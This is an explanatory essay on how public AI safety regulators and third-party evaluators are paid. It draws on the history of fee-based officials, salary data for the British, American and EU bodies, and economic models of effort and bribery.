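# Pay and incentives for public AI safety regulators and evaluators

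## Why regulators get fixed salaries, and the objection to them

Governments have begun to employ people to judge whether advanced AI systems are safe. Some test new models, for instance to learn whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Others enforce rules on the companies that build the models. Nearly all of them earn a fixed salary, which depends on their grade or contract and stays the same whether their decisions turn out well or badly. The alternative is performance pay, which rises or falls with a rating, an output or an outcome. Critics of public regulation have long argued that officials on fixed salaries have too little reason to be careful.

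These officials work for publicly funded bodies with different powers. Government testing institutes examine models but cannot order a company to do anything. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers have mostly given both institutes access to models by agreement. By contrast, under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine those who break the rules.

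Third-party evaluators work alongside the public bodies. They are private or non-profit organisations, independent of the developer, that test its models or check its safety practices. METR, an American non-profit funded mainly by donations, is one of them, and commercial firms sell similar services. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that third-party evaluation should grow into a profession of auditors with deep access to companies' confidential information, partly so that the public need not depend entirely on governments for the expertise. They report that developers who grant such access now usually do so through one-off contracts, and can influence the timing and scope of the evaluation and the publication of its findings. Like civil servants, these evaluators' staff mostly earn salaries, but their employers' money comes from different sources.

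### The objection

An insurer who underprices the risk of a warehouse fire pays when the warehouse burns. An investor who misjudges a company loses the stake. A civil servant who clears a dangerous product collects the same pay the next month. Set out as an argument, the objection has three premises:

1. Private parties who judge a risk badly lose money.
2. Salaried officials who judge a risk badly do not.
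3. Money at stake is what makes people careful.

If all of that is true, salaried officials will take less care than an insurer or investor who faces the same risk.

The objection to fixed salaries is older than the modern civil service. Boston Review's *Against the Profit Motive* recounts that members of Maryland's assembly argued in 1770 that officials would work less diligently for a fixed salary than for a payment per service. In 1887 the Republican congressman Thomas Brackett Reed argued for paying law enforcers by results because criminals act from self-interest and the officials who chase them need a similar incentive.

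The clearest modern statement about regulators comes from two law professors, Tung and Henderson (2012), in *Paying Bank Examiners for Performance*, written after the 2008 financial crisis. They blame pay for bank examiners' failure to act on problems they had already found. An examiner controls whether a report is complete and on time, and a superior can easily check it. Forcing a bank to change its lending is harder, because the bank resists, superiors may resist too, and the dispute can end in court or before a congressional committee. The examiner gains next to nothing if the bank survives, and so reports the problem to superiors and stops there. "They have no stake in doing more," Tung and Henderson write. They grant that many examiners want to serve the public, but argue that the public interest is a vague enough goal that people can persuade themselves a well-written report has met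 it.

This objection is more about acting on findings than making them, and it applies to some AI bodies better than others. It fits a regulator that can fine a developer but would rather avoid the fight. A testing institute without enforcement powers can do little with its findings except publish them or press the developer in private. For such an institute, the objection has to be about how hard the evaluators search for a dangerous ability, and whether they keep searching when the first week of tests finds nothing.

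Tung and Henderson propose paying bank examiners bonuses linked to the market value of a bank's debt and shares. They think this can work because banking, unlike most government work, has an objective measure of success that outsiders can observe. No traded security tracks the chance that an AI model will help someone start an epidemic, so even a reader who fully accepts their diagnosis of bank examiners could doubt that anyone can write an equivalent contract for AI evaluators.

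The premise about private losses holds only up to what the private party owns. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when it causes more harm than it can pay for, and the excess harm gives it no financial reason to take care. The premise about officials is true of money but less true of reputation and promotion, although civil-service job security weakens those incentives too. The argument depends mostly on the link between money and care, which in turn depends on what care means.

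### Careful and cautious

A safety evaluator can miss a danger by passing an unsafe system, or raise a false alarm by blocking or delaying a safe one. An evaluator can always make fewer errors of one kind by accepting more of the other, and it is easy to mistake this for diligence.

An invented example shows the difference between caution and care. Suppose 100 models come up for review and 10 of them are dangerous. A cautious official, who refuses anything with a warning sign, might stop 9 of the dangerous models and 40 of the 90 safe ones. A more relaxed colleague with the same test results might stop 4 dangerous models and 5 safe ones. The two differ only in how much suspicion it takes to make them refuse. Now suppose the relaxed official gets another month and better tests, and stops 9 dangerous models and still only 5 safe ones. That improvement comes from care. A careful decision is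 one made with as much effort and accuracy as the stakes justify, and it can be an approval or a refusal. Where a missed danger could kill a great many people, a careful official may rightly refuse on thin evidence, but the high stakes that justify the refusal don't excuse anyone from improving the evidence.

The distinction matters for pay because a penalty can easily make people more cautious without making them any more careful. Tung and Henderson observe that if a bank failure made an examiner much more likely to lose the job, the examiner's best course would be to stop the bank from taking much risk of any kind, which would hurt borrowers. They regard job security as a partial protection against this, and against banks that use political pressure to punish a conscientious examiner. An AI evaluator who expected to be fired after any accident would be in much the same position, because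 everyone would hear about an accident but hardly anyone would notice that a useful model had been released a year late.

### What salaries replaced

For more than a century, American governments paid many officials by results. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, describes the practice in *Against the Profit Motive* (2013), which covers 1780 to 1940. Judges charged fees for transactions in the cases they heard, and tax investigators kept a percentage of the evasions they discovered. Diplomats could lawfully accept a "gift" from a foreign government when they finalised a treaty, according to a passage that Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review new work, quotes from the book's first page.

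Parrillo (2014), in *The Banishment of the Profit Motive from American Government*, sorts these payments by whether the citizen wanted what the official was doing. A "facilitative payment" was a fee for something the person wanted, such as citizenship for an immigrant or a homestead on federal land for a settler. Officials received a "bounty" for work the person didn't want, such as action against a tax evader or a criminal defendant.

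Federal prosecutors, then called district attorneys, lived on bounties. In an interview for BackStory's *A Century of Reform*, Parrillo put the fees at roughly $10 for prosecuting a misdemeanour, $20 for an ordinary felony, and $50 or $100 for winning a case under the laws against alcohol or gambling. Lawmakers set higher fees for less popular laws because an unpaid or barely paid official who had to live among the people he policed would be tempted to leave them alone, and the fee gave him a reason to do his duty. Bounties were originally meant to prevent corruption, and they addressed the same passivity that Tung and Henderson found in bank examiners more than a century later.

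Fees did produce enforcement, but much of it was the wrong kind. The Boston Review essay notes that by the 1890s members of Congress were complaining of "frivolous and unnecessary" prosecutions and of poor men harassed over trivial offences. Congress put the district attorneys on salaries in 1896. The attorney general had worried that fees encouraged them to bring vexatious suits, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. The *History of the Office of the United States Attorney* records that the new salaries ran from $2,500 to $5,000 a year.

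Customs officials earned far more. Chester Arthur, the future president, took charge of the New York Custom House in 1871 on a salary of $6,500. Shares of fines and seized cargoes, known as moieties, brought his total income to more than $50,000, more than the president earned. In *Donovan v. United States*, an 1875 Supreme Court case about customs pay, Justice Clifford referred to a collector's "prescribed sum, called salary" and noted that it was much the smaller part of the income. Merchants had once paid their duties willingly, if loosely. Once officials were hunting for every infraction, importing became a game of cat and mouse, in the words of a review of Parrillo's book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In 1874, after investigators found that custom-house employees had improperly fined an importing company to increase their incomes, Congress repealed the moieties,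 and Arthur's income fell to $12,000.

Facilitative payments went wrong in the other direction. The official had a monopoly and could overcharge, so legislatures tried to fix a price for every service, but the lists never kept up with the services people wanted. Federal land officers once asked their superiors whether they could charge settlers who wanted help filling in forms, and the superiors refused because Congress had not listed that service. A deeper problem was that fees gave officials a reason to favour the people who paid them. Clerks who earned money on each naturalisation interpreted the law in immigrants' favour, and land officers paid for each homestead did the same for settlers. This was tolerable while land seemed endless, but Ariens (2014) explains in *Against the Profit Motive*, a review of Parrillo's book, that the fees came under attack once people saw land as limited,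 so that a grant to one claimant was a loss to another. Conservationists lobbied for salaried land agents, and nativists for salaried naturalisation examiners, because a salaried official lost no income by refusing an application. Parrillo points out that the change left some people worse off, since the fee-paid clerks had naturalised immigrants much faster and more willingly than the examiners who replaced them.

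Paying AI evaluators a fee for each model they clear would give them the same incentive as the land officer and push them towards missing dangers. A bonus for each dangerous ability they report would tempt them, like the prosecutor, to raise false alarms.

This history weakens the simple claim that money makes people careful, but it does not refute the stronger form of the objection. These officials were paid for acts that a clerk could count, such as convictions and grants, and prosecutors earned no more for convicting only the guilty. An insurer's money, by contrast, depends on what happens afterwards. The history also does not measure whether salaried officials chose their cases better. It is mainly evidence about why lawmakers changed the system, and their chief reason for ending bounties was public trust. Parrillo argues that bounty-driven enforcement did not reduce resistance to unpopular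 laws and may have increased it, because people comply more readily with officials they believe to be disinterested. He contrasts this with the usual explanation, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber and treats the salary as part of a secure career in a hierarchy. That explanation fits American district attorneys poorly, because they got salaries but still had to stand for election every few years.

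The Cato review doubts that salaried officials were ever disinterested. It argues that salaried prosecutors still pursue their own advantage by chasing high-profile convictions that will help them win higher office. That seems right as far as it goes, but it also counts against the objection to fixed salaries, because officials with careers to advance do have a stake in their decisions. The difficulty is that a famous conviction may advance a prosecutor's career whether or not it was sound.

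### Three jobs that pay has to do

Arguments about regulators' pay often fail to distinguish three things that an employer wants it to do. Pay has to attract able people, which depends mostly on how it compares with their outside option, the best job and pay they could get elsewhere. It should also encourage effort and accuracy, which depends on whether good work earns more than bad work. And it has to keep regulators loyal to the public, which depends mainly on who else is paying them or might do so later.

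A measure that helps with one of these can do nothing for another. Doubling every evaluator's salary would probably attract better applicants, but it would reward careless evaluators as much as careful ones. A bonus for each fault found would make evaluators work harder but might ruin their reputation for fairness.

Tung and Henderson object to fixed salaries because of their effect on effort, whereas the nineteenth-century reformers were worried mainly about loyalty. Some present-day defenders of fixed salaries accept that they have a drawback. In *Government is Special*, Michaels (2014) concedes that government has a "sometimes-listless workforce" that profit might motivate better, but argues that officials should resist using profit this way to preserve neutrality and public trust. The two sides can therefore agree on many facts and still disagree about pay, depending on how much they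 think salaries reduce diligence and how much diligence they would give up for officials who can't be bought.

A fixed salary doesn't guarantee a regulator's loyalty either. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favor the interests of those it regulates, can happen even when they pay the regulator no fee. One route is the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees. An examiner who hopes to work for a bank has a financial interest in that bank's good opinion, even on a government salary. Tung and Henderson suspect that banks like to hire examiners who work diligently but are passive when the bank pushes back. For AI auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between an auditor and a developer, in either direction.

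## What AI safety bodies pay and whom they can hire

Most people who can test advanced AI models could instead work for the companies that build them, and no government matches those companies' pay. Britain has tried to narrow the gap by adding an allowance to civil service salaries, while the United States has relied more on experts willing to accept federal pay.

### Britain's technical allowance

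The AI Security Institute pays its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, which combines an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance". The institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, explains that the name is civil service terminology. Staff receive the allowance in the same paycheck as their base salary and can spend it however they like.

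The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an August 2026 advert for researchers on the control of AI agents, sets out five levels. The institute's *Research Engineer*, an advert from 2025, used the same levels and offered the same total pay at each, but divided that pay differently.

| Level | Total salary, 2025 and 2026 | Base, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
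| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

Base salaries rose by 8 to 12 per cent between the two adverts, and allowances fell by the same number of pounds. At Level 5, for instance, the base rose by £5,815, and the allowance fell by that amount from its 2025 range of £49,195 to £59,195. A new recruit in 2026 therefore got the same total salary as one in 2025, but inflation had made it worth less.

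The recruit gained a little in pension, because the employer contributes 28.97 per cent of the base salary and nothing on the allowance. At Level 5 the contribution is almost £18,000 a year, a benefit that salary comparisons leave out. It would be much larger if it were calculated on the full pay of £105,000 or more.

Britain has raised its evaluators' pay without tying it to performance, such as whether their evaluations turn out to be right. Recruiters set the salary by the scope of the job and the candidate's experience. The August advert lists many benefits, including stipends for learning and home-office equipment, but no bonus.

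The allowance also goes only to technical staff. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for someone to help run its pay policy, at £44,620 a year. According to the advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, the new hire would work on retention and "non-standard reward approaches", which were top priorities for the institute's director and its chief technical officer. The advert does not define those approaches, but it suggests that the institute was not satisfied with its ability to keep staff.

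### Hiring outside open competition

The institute had trouble with slow hiring as well as salary. British civil servants normally have to win their jobs in a fair and open competition, which takes much longer than hiring at an AI company. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that the institute brought this problem to the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, in 2024. The people the institute wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying.

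The law lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. Officials usually request these exceptions case by case. For the institute, the Commission tried a "class approval", which gives a department permission to make a number of appointments of a given type before it knows who the candidates are. In return, the institute had to put candidates through technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had hired. The Commission started with a small number of appointments, allowed more once it was satisfied with the reporting, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

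All fifteen of the institute's appointments in the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* were temporary and approved for 24 months. The list covers senior appointments notified between April and October 2025. Pay Band 2 is the grade of a civil service director, who might run a large policy area. The fifteen include a head of testing and a head of alignment, but also research engineers and software engineers, who are listed because the Commission counts salary as well as grade. The institute probably has more time-limited staff than this, since the list omits junior appointments and anyone whose name the Commission withheld.

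The institute accepts technical applicants from almost any country and sponsors visas, but security vetting limits who can fill some posts. According to its careers page, the two more common clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who has just moved to Britain could therefore start work on many projects but not all.

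Judging by numbers, the package seems to have worked. The British science department's annual report, DSIT (2026), records that the institute grew to more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models. Some of these people had well-paid alternatives. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard graduate who chose to lead the institute's simulated attacks on AI systems over a tech job in San Francisco. His case doesn't show how many others made the opposite choice, but it fits with how the institute advertises itself. It mostly emphasises non-financial benefits: access to models before their release, influence over policy, and research without "product pressure". These appeal to what economists call mission motivation, the willingness to work hard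 or for less money because one values the purpose.

### American pay limits and "tours of duty"

The American centre was known as CAISI for most of 2026, but by October it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Most career federal employees cannot earn more than Congress allows for a particular rank of senior appointee, which was just under $200,000 in 2026. At the exchange rate in the New York Times report, the British institute's top technical salary of £145,000 comes to about $193,000. The two governments' ceilings are therefore close, and the British advantage in hiring comes more from a bigger budget and quicker appointments than from the maximum salary. American AI companies also pay more than British employers generally do, so the same salary is less competitive in the American market.

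Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he would prefer an organisation that talented people join for "tours of duty", and that he agreed this would take more money than CAISI had.

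A tour of duty is a sensible way to hire an expert whom the government could not afford for a whole career. Britain's 24-month appointments work similarly. The drawback is that people move between government and industry more often, since someone on a two-year posting has to think about the next job almost from the start.

Congress is considering a bill, H.R. 9363, that would write the centre into law. The House Science Committee's revised text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would let the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 "critical technical experts" without regard to the usual rules on hiring and pay. Their basic salary could be as high as the vice president's official rate, roughly $290,000. The power covers only basic pay, so the experts would get higher fixed salaries, as in Britain.

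Fifteen people at that maximum would cost about $4.4 million a year, nearly half of the $10 million that Congress gave the centre in fiscal 2026. The centre's budget also has to cover all other staff and the testing itself, so a higher pay ceiling is not much use without more funding. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

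Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" at the committee's June meeting and proposed $100 million a year instead. He also proposed removing the limit of 15 experts, but then withdrew both amendments, saying that nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee approved the bill unanimously. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum.

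The bill may have stopped at $20 million because of a House rule. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis from a publication on AI policy, reports that such bills cannot authorise more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for the centre. If so, neither the unanimous vote nor the small sum is much evidence of how large a budget members would accept. A broader draft law from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan did include the larger figure. It would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), but would also give the centre the job of licensing private organisations to audit AI developers. In Transformer's assessment, disagreement over the draft's limits on state AI laws had all but ended its chances in that Congress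 by July.

### How much larger the British budget is

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put the British institute's budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart, while Transformer put it at almost six times.

Both comparisons are reasonable because they count different American money. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million. Congress appropriated $10 million for the American centre in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, which makes the British budget nearly nine times larger. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, which brings the American total to about $15 million and the ratio down to just under six. Larger British figures, such as the £240 million in Mint's *AI oversight* and the £360 million in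 the New York Times report, are too big to be annual budgets, so they aren't comparable with one year of American spending.

The gap is likely to widen. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported on 24 October 2026 that the British government would invest another £120 million in the institute. If spread over three years, that would add £40 million a year, several times the American centre's whole appropriation.

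But a budget ratio is a poor guide to salaries. The British institute also spends money on things other than pay, such as grants to outside researchers. Transformer estimated that the institute had more than three times the American centre's staff, a much smaller difference than the one in funding.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission recruits for its AI Office under staff rules that apply across the EU's institutions. When it began hiring technology specialists in 2024, it advertised the posts for contract agents, who are not permanent officials and whose pay depends on their function group, grade and step. EU staff pay EU tax instead of national income tax, and those who moved to Brussels from another country can receive an expatriation allowance. Comparing their gross salaries with those in London or Washington therefore understates their relative take-home pay.

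The AI Office's pay rules leave managers little room to offer an AI specialist more than any other graduate at the same grade, and they include nothing like the British technical allowance. This is a problem because the AI Office is the only one of the three bodies whose work can lead to a fine. If it cannot hire people who understand a developer's technical defence, its legal powers will be less effective. But a regulator that can demand information from companies may need fewer elite researchers than an institute that has to discover a model's dangers for itself.

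### What the companies offer

Company pay is hard to reduce to one number because much of it is equity, meaning shares in the employer or rights to them. In 2025, adverts from Anthropic and OpenAI for research engineers in San Francisco commonly offered base salaries of $300,000 or more. Even without equity, an engineer could therefore expect at least $100,000 a year more than the top of the British scale or the usual federal limit. The vice-presidential rate in H.R. 9363 would close most of the gap in base salary for fifteen people, but no government body can offer equity.

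Equity affects employees' incentives as well as how much they earn. An engineer with shares in an AI company gains if the company does well and could lose a great deal if a release goes badly wrong. Critics of fixed salaries want officials to have this kind of personal stake. But the shares would also rise if the company released a dangerous model and nothing happened for several years, or if the harm fell on people who could never collect compensation. The higher pay at companies is therefore weak evidence that they have worked out how to reward careful safety decisions. It mostly shows how much pay a government must persuade recruits to give up.

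The same equity causes a problem for governments that hire from companies. A new evaluator who still holds shares in a former employer would have a direct financial interest in that employer's test results. Selling the shares removes the conflict but can mean giving up a large future gain, so moving to government can cost the evaluator more than the difference in salary.

### Who has left

Evidence about departures is mostly indirect. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American centre had lost staff, without giving a number. The British institute's leadership changed substantially during the year. Its website listed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist in June 2026, but its careers page now calls him the former chief scientist. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair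 of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Adam Beaumont had been interim director, but by 30 November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a public *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

Pay alone does not explain these staff changes. An interim director is meant to be replaced, and Leung took a new role at the same institute. High turnover among researchers would also be weak evidence of a pay problem, because departures are expected when contracts last two years. It would be more useful to know how many evaluators leave before their term ends and where they go. H.R. 9363 would go some way towards this by requiring an annual report on gaps in the centre's staffing, with recommendations on recruitment and retention.

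### Political pressure on the American centre

Pay explains very little of the turnover at the top of the American centre. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, agreed to run the centre in April 2026, presumably for much less than he could have earned elsewhere, but he was gone within days.

Accounts of Burns's removal differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department chose somebody else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in to remove him four days into the job, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. According to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, The Hill also reported that his ties to Anthropic were the reason.

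Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but none of these reports gives that as a reason, which suggests that the objection was to one particular company and not to hiring from AI companies in general. A government could reasonably refuse to let someone judge the models of a recent employer, but that concern would have covered OpenAI too. Other researchers will have noticed, and those considering a large pay cut to join the government now also have to weigh the risk of being dismissed in the first week because of a previous employer. A higher salary would only partly make up for that risk.

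Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and came to the Commerce Department from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He resigned in July after about three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *US AI safety agency head Chris Fall resigns after three months*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that, according to an official, everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent institute, took over as acting director. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still empty in November, according to the Associated Press.

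The centre's findings also became harder to see. In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Testing continued, and the centre still employed some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But Transformer found that the centre played only a marginal part in the government's decisions to restrict two Anthropic models and delay one of OpenAI's. The companies' reports on those models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre.

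This comparison can't separate the effect of talent from that of money or influence, because the British institute has more staff and a bigger budget. It is still evidence against the idea that good salaries are all an evaluator needs. Evaluators on a fixed salary still have a professional reputation to protect, which is one of their main remaining incentives to work carefully. The administration weakened that incentive when it halted publication, because other researchers can only judge work that they can read. If nobody outside government sees an assessment, its quality has less effect on its author's reputation.

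In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* gives the official explanation that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decision-making. A month later the Associated Press, citing two former officials, said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought the connection might bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

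The British case suggests that an evaluator can sit close to the head of government and still publish. In July 2026 the government announced that it would move its institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The institute was still publishing under its own name in November. The American centre, by contrast, lacked a settled right to publish and a director secure enough to insist on it.

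H.R. 9363 would only partly help with this. It would require the commerce secretary to appoint a director within three months, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. But the director would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal, and could choose whether to publish an evaluation.

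## What economic theory says about careful work on a fixed salary

Suppose an evaluator has finished the planned tests on a new AI model and found nothing alarming. Another ten days of testing would cut the chance of missing a dangerous ability from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A miss would cause £1 billion of harm. The extra days would be tedious, and the evaluator would want £5,000 to do them. We can use these invented numbers to compare what different people gain from the same extra care. Each party's gain is the one-percentage-point fall in risk multiplied by what that party would lose after a miss.

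| Who is deciding | Loss after a miss | Gain from the extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | £1 billion | £10 million |
| An insurer liable for up to £100 million | £100 million | £1 million |
| An official with a 30% chance of losing £200,000 | £60,000 on average | £600 |

The £200,000 is the future earnings the official might lose after a public failure, and the 30 per cent is the chance that anyone blames the official for it. Society gains 2,000 times the cost of the effort, and the insurer gains 200 times that cost. The official would give up £5,000 of comfort for £600, so on money alone the objection to fixed salaries is correct in this case.

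### How much private parties lose

The insurer's gain of £1 million is only a tenth of society's, but that makes no difference here because it is still far more than £5,000. It would matter if the tests also needed £3 million of computing time and specialist staff, because the insurer wouldn't pay that much even though society should.

The same applies to a judgment-proof firm. If a developer has £100 million of assets, liability gives it no reason to prevent the other £900 million of a £1 billion harm. It also has less reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses it could otherwise leave to the victims. This is a problem for any proposal to have insurers police AI developers.

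*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards, with regulation, which controls their precautions beforehand. It uses four considerations, which are who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer would be unable to pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

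Companies tend to understand their own products better than officials do, which is often a reason to rely on liability rather than regulation. This advantage is less clear for AI, because a developer knows its model but a government institute may know more about biological weapons. Liability also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas a testing body has to examine safe models too.

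By contrast, the chance of escaping a lawsuit strengthens the case for regulation, particularly when the harm falls on outsiders. Someone who caught a disease in an epidemic would have to show that a particular model had helped to start it. If the victims had only a 40 per cent chance of winning, the insurer's gain from the extra tests would fall from £1 million to £400,000. In the working-paper version, Shavell concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should be directly regulated.

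Investors have even less reason than the insurer to want the extra tests. A shareholder with £50 million in the developer can lose no more than that, so the tests are worth at most £500,000 to them. They could easily lose more than £500,000 if the delay let a competitor release first. The premise that private parties pay for their mistakes therefore holds reasonably well for small and medium harms, but it is weakest for very large ones, which are a main reason for having AI safety bodies.

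The insurer's tester would be an employee, probably on a salary, who does not own £100 million either. Shavell (1997), in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, starts from the usual rule that a firm should pay damages equal to the harm it does to strangers, so that it takes proper care and its prices reflect the full cost to society. He then considers firms that can penalise their own employees only to a limited extent. An insurer can dismiss a careless risk assessor but can't recover £100 million from her. Its owners still have a reason to check her work because they have £1 million at stake, while the official's managers have no comparable sum of their own at stake.

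### Finding the missing £4,400

On selfish grounds alone, running the tests would leave the official £4,400 worse off. Mission motivation would make up the difference if the official personally valued preventing the harm at £440,000, since cutting the risk by one percentage point would then be worth £4,400. That valuation is less than a twentieth of a penny for each pound of harm to other people. Most people who choose to work at a safety institute probably care at least that much, although it's hard to feel strongly about cutting a risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent when nobody will ever know whether it mattered.

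Supervision could have the same effect. Suppose a manager reads the test logs and has a 22 per cent chance of noticing that the official skipped the ten days. If getting caught would cost the official a promotion worth £20,000, the expected loss from skipping them is also £4,400.

The government could instead punish misses more harshly. With a 30 per cent chance of blame, the official would need to face losing about £1.67 million. Very few civil servants have that much, so the official is in effect judgment-proof too. Harsher punishment also creates a worse problem once the official can say no.

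Suppose that refusing the model would deprive society of £50 million in benefits, and that the extra tests raise no false alarms. The official suffers for a miss, as before, but not for a false alarm.

| Choice | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the official |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the model today | £50 million | £0 |
| Approve it today | £20 million | £1,200 |
| Test for ten more days, then decide | £10 million | £5,600 |

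The official ranks the three choices (testing, immediate approval and refusal) in the opposite order from society. Multiplying the penalty for misses by ten helps only a little. Testing would then cost the official £11,000 and immediate approval £12,000, so the official would prefer testing to approval, but refusing would still cost nothing. An official who intends to refuse has no use for test results, so a heavy penalty for misses can reduce the amount of testing.

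Staff at a testing institute that can't refuse a model could also protect themselves, by attaching a serious warning to every report. For extra testing to be an official's best choice, refusing a model would also have to carry a personal penalty, which is hard to impose fairly when nobody learns whether a blocked model was safe.

### A salary worth keeping

An official on a fixed salary can still lose it if caught misbehaving. Becker and Stigler built a theory of official honesty on this in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). In *Corruption Lecture*, a set of MIT teaching slides, Olken reduces the theory to four quantities: the official's salary *w*, the pay *v* available elsewhere after dismissal, a bribe *b*, and the chance *p* of detection.

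An honest official receives *w*. A corrupt one receives *v* if detected, and both the bribe and the salary if not. Honesty therefore pays at least as well when

*w* ≥ *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*b* + *w*).

Subtracting (1 − *p*)*w* from both sides and dividing by *p* gives

*w* − *v* ≥ *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The premium is the amount by which the job pays better than the alternative. To deter a bribe of £20,000, the premium has to be at least £20,000 if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, and at least £180,000 if the chance is only 10 per cent. Even a fixed salary can be an incentive if it is high, because the official has more to lose.

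The same reasoning applies to laziness, except that an employer can take back a bribe but not ten days of rest. The premium therefore has to be at least the value of the effort saved divided by the chance of getting caught. If a manager catches skipped tests half the time, a £10,000 premium is enough to make £5,000 of effort worthwhile. If the skipped tests come to light only when a disaster happens and someone traces it back to them, the chance is 1 per cent times 30 per cent, and the premium has to be £1.67 million again, which is much more than it would cost to have someone read the logs.

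Many AI evaluators could earn more at a company, so the premium in the formula is negative for them, and moving to a company job after dismissal would raise their pay. But someone dismissed for taking a bribe or faking test results would probably not get that job. Disgrace lowers *v*, and for a well-qualified evaluator most of the financial deterrent must come from that reduction.

Short contracts weaken the incentive as well. A premium of £20,000 a year is worth £30,000 to someone with eighteen months left and less than £2,000 to someone with one month left. The premium also has to depend on good behaviour. If an official can lose the post within days because of a previous employer, as Collin Burns did at the American centre, honest work protects the salary much less.

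Paying a premium costs public money and gives officials more than they could earn elsewhere. Becker and Stigler's solution was to charge recruits for the job. With a £20,000 bribe and a 10 per cent chance of detection, a recruit would pay £180,000 on entry and earn it back by staying honest. In theory, a high enough entry fee would let the government cut detection almost to nothing and save the cost of audits. Olken points out that a government holding large entry fees would be tempted to dismiss people without cause.

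Some evidence suggests that salary and detection have to work together. Olken describes a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of hospitals in Buenos Aires, where the city began a crackdown on corruption in 1996. The prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by about 15 per cent while monitoring was most intense, and stayed about 10 per cent below their original level after it eased. Hospitals with better-paid purchasing officers got lower prices only in the later period. That fits the formula, since officers who expect to be caught need no premium. Before the crackdown, detection may have been so unlikely that no ordinary premium was enough. The hospitals did not set these salaries at random, so the better-paid officers may have differed in other ways.

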